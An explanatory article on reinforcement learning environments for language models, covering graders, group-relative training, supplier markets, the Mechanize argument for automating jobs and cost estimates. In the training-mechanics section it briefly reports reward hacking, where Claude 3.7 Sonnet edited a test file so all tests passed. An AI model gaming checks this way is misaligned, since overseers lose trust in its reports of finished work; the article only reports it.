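# Can Buying Reinforcement Learning Environments Lead to Broad Job Automation?

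## What is a reinforcement learning environment, and why do laboratories buy them?

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of program code, in which an AI model can act and see the results. AI laboratories use environments to train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Laboratories build some environments themselves and buy others from a young industry of suppliers. Some people believe that AI progress is now limited mainly by a shortage of environments, and that training on enough of them would produce systems able to do most jobs.

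In pre-training, a language model processes a large part of the text on the internet and learns to predict each next fragment of it. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and lets the model practise tasks. In *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), Barber and Denain date the present wave to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since widened the range of tasks and used far more computing power to train on them. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel credit this later training with all of OpenAI's gains over 18 months, arguing that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series shared one pre-trained base. That claim comes from outside analysts, not from OpenAI. More plausibly, they also argue that the internet supplied ready-made text for pre-training but no comparable stock of graded tasks exists, so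 somebody has to build most of them from scratch.

### One task from start to finish

In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to edit workbooks, and one of their examples shows all the parts. The environment is a working installation of Microsoft Excel, with tools for reading cells, filling in formulas and running short programs. Each attempt gets its own folder, so simultaneous attempts cannot overwrite one another's files.

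A task is one objective inside the environment, consisting of an instruction and a grader. Here the workbook has two sheets. The instruction is to check whether cell B1 holds the same entry on both and, if so, to copy the value in D1 of the second sheet into the blank D1 of the first. The grader opens the model's workbook in Excel, recalculates it and compares the relevant cells with those in a correct copy, giving 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

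A complete attempt is called a rollout. In the example that Chi and colleagues print, the model reads cell B1 on both sheets and finds the same street address. It then reads the number 15100 in cell D1 of the second sheet, runs a few lines of code to copy the number to the first sheet and save the file, and reopens the workbook to check the result.

Suppose the model attempts this task 64 times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ. It leaves the right number in the right cell in 16 attempts, and in the other 48 it writes to the wrong cell, fails to save or runs out of turns. The pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader accepts, is 25%.

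What happens next depends on the training method. A common family of methods compares the attempts in a group with one another; it goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and sampled 64 answers to each question. Each attempt receives a number called its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

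With 16 successes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The procedure changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. A cap limits how far one update can change these probabilities. Every step in an attempt carries the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Only comparison over many attempts can eliminate the unnecessary step.

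The update depends on the score, regardless of how the model obtained it. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the work the task's author intended. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which edited a test file so that every test passed, instead of writing code that would pass the original tests.

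Chi and colleagues used 16 attempts per task, not 64. They trained for 60 steps, with 64 tasks per step drawn from a pool of 5,928. On a separate set of spreadsheet problems, the model's success rate rose from 19.3% to 23.4%. Their headline figure, a rise from 12.0%, includes the effect of better tools and instructions added before training. Commercial runs are much larger. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) generating over 100 million rollouts in four weeks from a pool of nearly one million tasks.

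### Why the tasks must be hard but solvable

If all 64 attempts succeed or all 64 fail, every score equals the average, so the formula gives every attempt an advantage of zero. The attempts then produce what *F-GRPO* (2026) calls "zero learning signal", and the computing power used on them is wasted. This problem shapes the market for environments. The table shows the advantages for several results on a 64-attempt task.

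| Successes out of 64 | Pass rate | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6% | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 16 | 25% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 45 | 70% | +0.65 | −1.54 |
| 64 | 100% | 0 | – |

When only one attempt in a group succeeds, training reinforces it very strongly, so a task that the model almost never solves can still be worth having. But at least one attempt has to succeed. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of 8 attempts will contain at least one success in about 15% of cases, a group of 64 in about 73%, and a group of 128 in about 92%. Many researchers still use small groups because attempts take computing power. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, describes runs with 8 and with 16 attempts per problem.

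The usual remedy for dead groups is to discard them. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, found that the share of problems with a perfect score kept growing during training, so fewer problems in each batch contributed anything. It discarded every problem with a pass rate of 0% or 100% and kept sampling until the batch was full. Adding this step to its other changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. However, *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the hardest problems are the most likely to be discarded, which shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty. It proposes adapting the number of attempts to the problem.

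A grader that gives partial credit can also make a hard task useful for training. Coding tasks commonly give credit only if a program passes every test. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *CodeLift* that a nearly correct program then scores the same as a hopeless one. They gave partial credit instead, with more weight on the tests that fewer attempts passed, and got better results. So whether a task is too hard depends on the model, the number of attempts and the grader.

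As a rule of thumb, several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One reason, separate from the formula, is that a task with a 0% pass rate may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee still liked to include some tasks at 0%, because the model may become able to solve them after practising on easier ones. The same interviewee suggested retiring a task at around 70%, probably because little remains to gain from it and the same computing power is better used on a harder one. The formula alone does not justify that cutoff, since a pass rate of 70% gives exactly as much contrast within a group of attempts as one of 30%.

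These numbers come from a small study published in January 2026, for which Barber, a guest author, and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups, younger AI companies and leading laboratories. They held calls with nine people, took written answers from the other nine, and asked four more only for a sanity check. The quotations are anonymous, and Barber and Denain do not explain how they found their interviewees or how many came from each kind of employer. Many of the quotations come from founders who sell environments and so have an interest in making good ones seem scarce. The article appeared in a newsletter for Epoch AI's more informal and opinionated pieces, and represents only its two authors' views. It is weak evidence for any exact threshold, though it is good evidence of how people in the trade talk and work.

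Reflection reports that it defined difficulty relative to "a particular model" and rejected tasks on which all or most attempts in a group got the same score. It started with several million tasks and kept fewer than about a third. During training, the share of competitive programming problems that the model reliably solved rose from about 10% to about 70%. Laboratories therefore need harder tasks as their models improve, which largely explains why they return to their suppliers.

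### From code repositories to imitation offices

Environments differ in what the model can act on and how a grader tells success from failure. The first four rows below follow examples from Barber and Denain, and the last describes the office work in Reflection's training.

| Environment | Example of a task | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository, frozen at one point in its history | Fix a bug | Runs the tests that failed before the fix |
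| Copy of Airbnb | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates | Checks the final answer |
| Copy of a Bloomberg financial terminal | Find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies | Compares the figures with the correct ones |
| Copy of Excel | Build a table of revenue by region from raw data | Compares the result with a reference solution |
| Workspace with a client's or employer's documents | Produce the report or presentation that a manager has requested | A judging model inspects the files and scores them against a weighted list of criteria |

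The number of tasks per environment varies widely. A copy of an application takes a lot of effort to build, but its data and menus can then support hundreds of different instructions. A coding environment more often holds a single task. The builder takes a snapshot of the repository from just before a particular change and uses the tests that accompanied the change as the grader. Each change needs its own snapshot, but snapshots are relatively easy to set up. A count of "environments" therefore means little unless one knows which kind is being counted. It also depends on how the word is used, since some people in the industry apply it to a whole collection of tasks and others to each task.

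Builders also join applications together. Kourabi and Patel describe combining a copy of the messaging program Slack with a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can write halfway through a programming job to ask for an extra feature. Reflection trained on company workflows in manufacturing, finance, insurance, law and other fields. Its tool-use tasks each offered the model about 62 tools on average, and in 59% of them the model had to ask a simulated user questions, over about 13 turns on average. Such tasks are closer to a day at work than a single bug fix is, but they also leave more room for something in the simulation to break.

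### Who builds them, and what for

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialist firms by January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Some build copies of websites, while others, such as Mechanize, concentrate on software engineering. Prime Intellect instead publishes its environments openly. Companies that grew by supplying human-labelled data or recruiting experts, including Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, also supply environments. Their advantage is access to experts. An engineer can build an imitation accounting system, but it takes an accountant to write a realistic assignment, work out the expected solution and decide what deserves credit.

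The laboratories also have their own teams building environments. Building in-house avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps training priorities secret, and the laboratories' staff are the experts on AI research. Software companies are a fourth group. The makers of Salesforce or Slack know their products' quirks better than any imitator. Barber and Denain see partnerships like the one between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, as signs that software companies are helping laboratories build environments, but this is an inference they have not confirmed. Google already owns the spreadsheet, mail and document programs that others have to copy.

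Laboratories buy tasks partly for their quality and difficulty. Reflection tried open-source tasks, purchased tasks and its own automated production. The open-source tasks helped early on but needed heavy filtering for a strong model. The purchased tasks were good and difficult, "but expensive", and the company relied on its own pipelines for quantity. Laboratories also buy for speed, because a contractor with thousands of experts on its books can staff a project sooner than a laboratory can hire. Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a single year.

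Laboratories use the environments they buy mainly for reinforcement learning. A second use is testing, because a graded task can measure a model as well as train it; one start-up employee put the demand for training at 10 to 20 times the demand for tests. A third use is producing example data. The laboratory keeps successful rollouts and trains a model to imitate them directly, as Reflection did with attempts by an earlier version of its own model before it began reinforcement learning. Imitation needs only one good attempt, whereas group comparison needs a mixture of good and bad ones, so imitation suits tasks that lack a reliable grader. According to one founder, laboratories that trail the leaders tend to favour imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Suppliers often cannot tell which of these uses their customers have in mind, so a laboratory's purchases are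 only a rough guide to how much trial-and-error training it does.

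## What is the argument that more environments will lead to automated jobs?

The most detailed public case for buying environments comes from Mechanize, a San Francisco company that builds them. Its founders made the case in two essays, *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) from May 2025 and *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) from June. Taken together, the essays argue as follows:

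1. AI models fail at whole jobs because nobody has trained them on suitable data. Better algorithms are not the missing piece.
2. Reinforcement learning produces narrow skills because the existing environments are few and crude.
3. Language models were once narrow too. Training on a huge and varied body of text gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the ability to do many tasks that nobody had trained it for.
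4. Training across thousands of rich, varied environments should therefore produce a model that adapts quickly to new kinds of work.

The conclusion suits its authors, who sell environments. On its website, Mechanize says its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. The site lists Sholto Douglas as an investor, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?* introduced him in 2025 as scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (not the Dylan Patel who analyses the environment market with Kourabi), is also an investor, so he stands to gain if the argument is right, even though he is a leading critic of the approach.

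In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was in talks to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) later reported that the hiring deal had gone through, and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers have reportedly moved to Google DeepMind. Google wanted better coding models, so the deal is some evidence that Mechanize's expertise is valuable for software, but it isn't evidence that this expertise will automate other jobs.

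### Can more data make up for inefficient learning?

Erdil and colleagues noted that by 2025 models beat most software engineers on narrow coding problems, yet engineers who used them for real work had to watch them closely. They accept that models learn far less efficiently than people do, but argue that automation doesn't have to wait for this to be fixed. They cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that, over decades, general methods using huge amounts of computing power have beaten methods that researchers designed by hand. In their view, what these general methods lack is data. All the text available in 1980 would have been far too little to train GPT-4, whatever the computing power, and they thought that in 2025 there was likewise far too little data to automate software engineering.

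*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) adds the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that took more computing power to train than GPT-3 but could only play Go. The paper attributes the difference in abilities mainly to the training data. The two systems also differed in design, but no design would have enabled a model to learn to write essays from Go games alone. The example therefore supports the modest claim that data limits what a model can learn.

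The argument requires that suitable data will be cheaper or quicker to produce than a better algorithm. A shortage of data is not enough to support it, because an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would need much less data.

Patel pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on this point in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. (One of the episode's sponsors, Labelbox, sells environments.) Loosely paraphrasing Sutton, Patel said that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that the same complaint applies to pre-training, which worked even though models read trillions of words, far more than any person does. He called this gap between models and people a genuine puzzle that probably does not matter.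 He suggested that training a model is partly like evolution and partly like individual learning, because a brain starts life with a lot of structure and a model starts as random numbers.

This is a good answer to the claim that inefficient learning can never lead to general ability, but it does not address the cost of environments. Laboratories could use text inefficiently because it already existed.

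The founders plan to train a model first on data from professionals doing the job, and then with reinforcement learning in environments. Without the human examples, the model might fail every attempt at a difficult task and so learn nothing from it.

### Too few environments, or too crude?

In May 2025, Erdil and colleagues explained the founders' complaint about quality by comparing a model's training to learning software engineering without internet access or standard tools. The usual Slack connection, for instance, lacked search and notifications, and most environments did not let a model work with more than two others. Graders were also limited, because running tests is much easier than scoring whether code will be easy to maintain or whether the model understood a customer with only a vague idea of what they wanted.

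Other people in the field agree that many environments are poor. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "everyone" has an AI model throw together a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. One founder told them that math tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. The researcher Ross Taylor complained to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, that people build puzzles and games instead of asking which new abilities they want a model to acquire. Some of this criticism is now out of date. Reflection's office tasks, which include dozens of tools and simulated users to question, are very different from the environments that the founders described.

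This premise can be used to excuse any disappointing result. When extra training does not bring a leap in ability, somebody can always say that the environments were bad and that good ones are coming. A sceptical post from September 2025 mocks this excuse in its title, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. A researcher could test the premise by holding computing power fixed, varying the number or quality of the environments, and measuring the model in environments it has never seen. If better environments did not improve its performance there, the premise would be wrong.

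Too few environments and overly crude environments are different problems, and with a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the other. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues for more variety in the rules by which environments respond to a model's actions. An accounting system in which a manager has to approve each payment would add new rules, whereas ten thousand extra tasks in one imitation spreadsheet would only add practice with the existing ones.

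Other sources put the realism of environments ahead of their number. The description of Making Mind's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* (2026), a podcast episode with an engineer from Amazon's AGI Lab, ranks environments alongside models, data and computing power. It favors simulations that reproduce every quirk of a website over thousands of basic ones. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) likewise calls for "fidelity over sheer count".

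Two months after calling for thousands of environments, Mechanize's founders also argued, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), that laboratories should prefer a smaller number of tasks, built by hand by full-time experts over months, to large numbers of generated ones, because training on a poor task uses as much computing power as training on a good one. This is consistent with the earlier essay, since a laboratory could in principle buy thousands of excellent environments, but it makes the plan much more expensive and less like the one that produced GPT-3.

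### How good is the comparison with GPT-3?

Before GPT-3, developers usually pre-trained a model on general text and then trained it again for each task, such as translation or answering questions. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning in 2025 was at the same stage as language models before GPT-3, with models trained separately for each narrow skill and performing poorly outside it.

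Amodei describes the same pattern in GPT-1 and GPT-2. As he remembers it, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of fiction, and the model did poorly on other kinds of text. General ability appeared only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad collection of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path as laboratories move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He is a good witness to the earlier change because he saw it from inside OpenAI, but he has a stake in the forecast because he runs a company that has bet on reinforcement learning.

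Language models became more general as their training data became more varied, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from variety, because GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1. Amodei himself attributes progress to computing power, the quantity of data and the length of training as well as breadth.

The comparison with GPT-3 is weakest on supply, because the text OpenAI used already existed, while most graded tasks have to be built. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and ask the reader to imagine writing an entire pre-training corpus by hand. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. They estimate that a person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of non-stop work, whereas writing the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of GPT-3's training text would take tens of thousands of years. They guess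 that reinforcement learning will need around 10,000 years' worth of tasks. GPT-3 is evidence of what a model can do once such varied training material exists, but it isn't evidence that anyone can afford to create it.

Another difference is how much a model learns from each attempt. In pre-training, every token is a small lesson. In reinforcement learning, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out, a model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If the grader only passes or fails an attempt, information theory limits how much the result can convey. For a task with pass rate *p*, the average is:

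information per attempt, in bits = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The result of a pass-or-fail attempt carries at most 1 bit of information, which happens when the model passes 50% of the time. It carries 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25% and 0.14 bits at 2%. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the average attempt at a frontier training task takes around 100,000 tokens, so a model could generate that many tokens and get less than one bit of information from the result.

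However, bits are a poor measure of usefulness. Much of the information in web text concerns trivial matters, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, whereas a good grader's score shows whether the work got done. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model already trained on web text, so the model has less left to learn. The low information rate is a reason to expect high computing costs, but not to think that general ability cannot emerge.

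A final weakness is that environments are a skewed sample of work. The web contains text on almost every subject, but environment builders favour tasks that a grader can score. Step 4 therefore holds only if skills spread from work that is easy to check to work that is hard to check. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw substantial spread of this kind, though he gave no figures. He was less sure about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel replied that relying so heavily on checkable tasks suggests a lack of faith in generalization, since people get better at both kinds. Amodei granted that skills might spread only part of the way. A model could then be excellent at programming but still unable to take over a job that depends on judgement.

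### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues propose to ease the supply problem by using software, which, like text, already exists in huge quantities. In replication training, a model rebuilds an existing program. Each task consists of a detailed specification and a reference implementation, which is a working version of the original. The grader accepts the model's version only if it behaves exactly like the original.

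If the task is to copy a tool that computes a short fingerprint, or hash, for any file, a grader could run the original and the copy on a thousand files and compare the results. The original program supplies the correct answers, so no expert has to decide what a good answer looks like. The founders suggest starting with obscure command-line tools for hashing and encryption, then moving on to websites, professional software and games.

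Having models rebuild old programs is meant to train the skills the work requires, not to produce more copies. To rebuild a 10,000-line encryption tool, one of the founders' examples, a model has to read long instructions accurately, carry them out without slips, and find and fix its own earlier mistakes. It has to keep doing this through work that might take a person a month, without settling for something that only looks finished. The founders thought the models of 2025 were bad at all of this, and exact matching penalises each of these failings.

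They admit some difficulties. Good tests still take a lot of engineering, since a grader can compare two programs only on inputs that somebody thought to try. For large programs, builders would probably also have to give partial credit or set smaller tasks, such as reproducing a single feature. The work is also artificial. Engineers do sometimes reproduce a program exactly, for example when they move old software to a new system, but much of their ordinary work is deciding what a program should do, which is already specified in replication training.

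Barnett and colleagues ask whether replication training will automate all labour and answer, "We doubt it." They expect it to produce systems that can complete complex software projects from precise designs, but not necessarily ones that can manage people or plan well outside software. They call it a possible bridge to a later method. The founders also did not expect every job to disappear soon. Erdil and colleagues thought that software engineering might be one of the first white-collar jobs to start being automated and one of the last to disappear completely. Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu opens with a chapter headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

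### Must environments cover every job?

People who favour buying more environments may be making either of two arguments. The coverage argument is that a model learns a job by practising that job's skills, so somebody has to build environments for each kind of work. The generalization argument is that training on a broad enough sample of environments makes a model good at work in general, including work that no environment contains.

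In their GPT-3 essay, the founders of Mechanize make the generalization argument, promising models that adapt to "entirely new tasks". A month later, Besiroglu and colleagues made an argument much closer to coverage. They wrote that an AI infrastructure engineer would need environments that comprehensively test the work, including security, fault tolerance and the ability to foresee bottlenecks. They added that training an effective lawyer would require a grader able to judge legal arguments and whether they would prevail in court.

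Mercor (2025), which also sells environments, gives the economic case for coverage. People pay the cost of filing tax returns repeatedly, but somebody only has to pay once to teach a model to do it. That is worthwhile because millions of people file tax returns, whereas an environment for a procedure used in only one office might cost more than the labour it saves. The coverage version of the argument therefore requires most paid work to consist of tasks common enough to repay the cost of building environments for them.

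A more ambitious way to cover the economy would be to train models on real work instead of simulations. ForkLog, citing The Information, reports that an unnamed OpenAI executive privately expected "the entire economy" to become an "RL machine", with models learning from recordings of professionals at work. This anonymous, third-hand remark is weak evidence of OpenAI's plans, but it shows that companies selling environments are not the only ones considering the idea of covering the economy.

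Amodei holds the generalization version of the argument. Patel asked him why companies build environments to teach models to use Slack if models will soon learn such things as they go. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, which aims to gather enough varied data for the model to generalize rather than to cover a specific skill. Erdil and colleagues similarly hoped that richer environments would eventually produce models able to learn from their successes and failures in real jobs.

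The two versions lie at opposite ends of a range. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy contains 100,000 kinds of task. Laboratories would need 100,000 environments if practice in each one prepared a model for only one kind of task, but only 1,000 if each prepared it for 100 kinds, with no overlap. Whether the plan is affordable therefore depends on how much practice transfers between tasks. That is hard to infer from what laboratories buy, because a laboratory that buys a copy of Slack may want a model that can use Slack, or may just want to add variety to the model's practice.

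## Does an environment cost less than the labour it could replace?

Environments are very cheap compared with wages for work that millions of people do, but for a chore that only one laboratory or office does, they can cost more than ten years of the labour they would save. Most of this difference comes from the number of workers over whom the cost is spread, as Mercor's example of tax returns suggested.

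### What a task costs to buy

Most public prices come from two January 2026 articles, one by Barber and Denain and the other by Kourabi and Patel. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reported newer prices in November, for the records of people's work that laboratories in China buy to train on. The dollar figures for China assume about seven yuan to the dollar.

| What the laboratory buys | Reported price | Source |
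|---|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain, several interviewees |
| Unusually complex software task | up to about $20,000, but rarely | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain, one interviewee |
| Record of real user behaviour (China) | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($140–$430) | Huxiu |
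| Record of complex work across several tools (China) | about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) | Huxiu |

The range for a typical task is the most reliable of these figures, because a founder who sells tasks quoted it and a researcher at a younger AI company confirmed it. The Chinese prices are only a rough check, because they are for items of training data, which may not come with a grader.

Pay rates make the range plausible. An undated job advertisement, OpenTrain AI's *RL Environment Developer*, offers $50 to $150 an hour. At $100 an hour, $200 pays for two hours of work and $2,000 for 20, before the supplier takes any profit. At that rate, the $300,000 for a good copy of Slack would pay one developer for about a year and a half.

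*The data industry is still immature* repeats a report that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million on a single environment. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the lower prices, because an environment with 500 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $1 million.

Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to an environment cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. Kourabi and Patel add that a laboratory buys a website copy once and reuses it for later models, so the cost per model falls. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers partly to push prices down, and that investors in those suppliers may end up subsidising the laboratories. Some of today's prices may therefore be below the suppliers' costs.

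Realistic tasks can also need expensive raw material. According to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), Mercor has been trying to buy code, Slack messages, emails and other internal records from failed or acquired start-ups, offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A very low price may mean that nobody did the work properly. Huxiu describes a Beijing laboratory that ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers at 50 yuan each. After several layers of subcontractors took their share, the students who wrote them earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Buyers usually check only 3–5% of such an order, so the contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. This order was for questions and answers, but a supplier of environments has the same temptation if the buyer can't check every task.

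### What it costs to train on a task

After buying a task, a laboratory has to pay for the computing power to run its model on the task many times. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated this cost from the price of xAI's Grok 4 model, which was then $15 per million output tokens. A laboratory could sell the same computing power to customers at that price, so they counted the lost income as the cost of training.

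Epoch AI had found that the length of models' outputs was growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues raised their figure of 100,000 tokens per attempt to 500,000 for the following year. With 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, the cost of one training run is:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per task

They assumed that a laboratory would use each task in five runs, counting both research and final training, for a total of $2,400. At the 2025 length of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $96 per run, or $480 in total. This fits their advice that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient. Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as an estimate of what laboratories spend, but it was a forecast for the following year, and nobody has published a measurement to check it against.

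Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a lower figure in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). Greenblatt guessed that training on a hard software engineering task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

The commenter jsd compared the two estimates. The number of attempts is roughly the same in both, because 64 attempts in each of five runs make 320, which is within Greenblatt's range. The estimates differ in the cost of each attempt, which is $7.50 in the Mechanize calculation. jsd added that 500,000 tokens did not seem especially high for hard software tasks, which often take millions.

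Greenblatt replied that laboratories also train on many smaller tasks and don't necessarily use many tokens on most of them. Customers also pay a mark-up, which could easily make the price three times the laboratory's own cost. Greenblatt accepted that the gap would be much smaller for the hardest software tasks alone. There was a separate disagreement about the price of tasks. Greenblatt expected laboratories to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing power to train in them, because they can buy more computing power much more easily than more environments.

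Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's copy of the post, thought Greenblatt's estimate was ten or a hundred times too low. This reader multiplied about 100 training steps by about 100 attempts per step to get 10,000 attempts. However, that seems to be the total for a whole training run, and a single task would get that many attempts only if the laboratory repeated it at every step. Reflection's figures of over 100 million attempts on nearly a million tasks work out to roughly 100 attempts per task.

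The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. The third and last rows change one assumption in the Mechanize calculation.

| Assumptions | Cost per attempt | Total attempts | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | 320 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 tokens, without a threefold mark-up | $2.50 | 320 | $800 |
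| Greenblatt, lowest | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
| Greenblatt, highest | $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 million tokens at the full price | $15.00 | 320 | $4,800 |

Removing the mark-up brings the Mechanize figure within Greenblatt's range. Longer attempts would raise it, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects attempts at the hardest tasks that models can do about half the time to take more than a million tokens. Both estimates could be roughly right, with Greenblatt's applying to a typical task and Mechanize's to a very hard one. Automating whole jobs probably requires many very hard tasks, so $2,400 is the more cautious figure. It still excludes some costs, such as updating the model after each group of attempts and running the simulated software.

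### When does an environment pay for itself?

An environment saves more than it costs if:

*N* × *h* × *s* × (*w* − *c* − *k*) × *L* > *T* × (*p* + *q*) + *E*

The left side is the value of the labour saved and the right side is the cost of the training. The symbols mean:

- *N*: the number of workers who do this kind of work
- *h*: the hours that each of them spends on it per year
- *s*: the share of those hours that the trained model can take over
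- *w*: what an hour of a worker's time costs
- *c*: the inference cost of doing an hour's worth of that work with the model
- *k*: the cost of having a person check that work
- *L*: the number of years before the work changes so much that the training is no longer useful
- *T*: the number of tasks in the environment
- *p* and *q*: the purchase price and the computing cost of each task
- *E*: the cost of the simulated software, if the supplier charges for it separately

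The total saving grows with the number of workers, while the cost of training stays the same, so almost any environment can pay for itself if enough people do the work. The exception is when inference and checking together cost at least as much as the worker, because the saving per worker, *w* − *c* − *k*, is then zero or negative.

Inference may be too expensive at first, but its cost is falling fast. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. In one comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on a difficult mathematics test in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million,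 but each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI warns that such comparisons may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable in general than their test scores suggest.

The cost of checking may fall more slowly. Kourabi and Patel discuss GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a human expert's. In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat the human about 71% of the time. An employer using it would still have to identify the other 29% of the work, which was worse than the human's. If checking a report takes nearly as long as writing it, the model saves little even when most of its reports are good.

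### A large occupation and a single laboratory

Two examples show how much the number of workers matters. The numbers are round figures chosen for illustration, not official wage statistics.

Suppose an occupation has two million workers, each working 2,000 hours a year at $50 an hour. Their wages total $200 billion a year. If a laboratory buys 100,000 tasks at $2,000 each and spends another $2,400 per task on computing power, the total is $440 million, or 0.22% of one year's wages. Adding faithful copies of 100 software products at $300,000 each would cost another $30 million.

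Suppose also that each hour of work the model takes over costs $5 in inference and $15 in checking, leaving a saving of $30. If the model takes over 5% of the occupation's hours, it saves $6 billion a year, which covers the cost of training in less than four weeks. To break even within a year, it would need to take over only about 0.4% of the hours, or just over seven hours per worker. Even if every task cost $20,000 to buy, the total would be $2.24 billion, about 1.1% of the occupation's annual wages.

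The weak point is the assumption that 100,000 tasks would enable the model to take over even 5% of the work. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which Mercor used 1,928 tasks to train an open model from Alibaba's Qwen series. On 480 separate tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At typical prices, the training tasks would cost between about $0.4 million and $3.9 million, which is cheap for such an improvement. But the model still failed almost three-quarters of the test tasks, so an employer could not have handed it the work. The figures also come from a company that sells such tasks.

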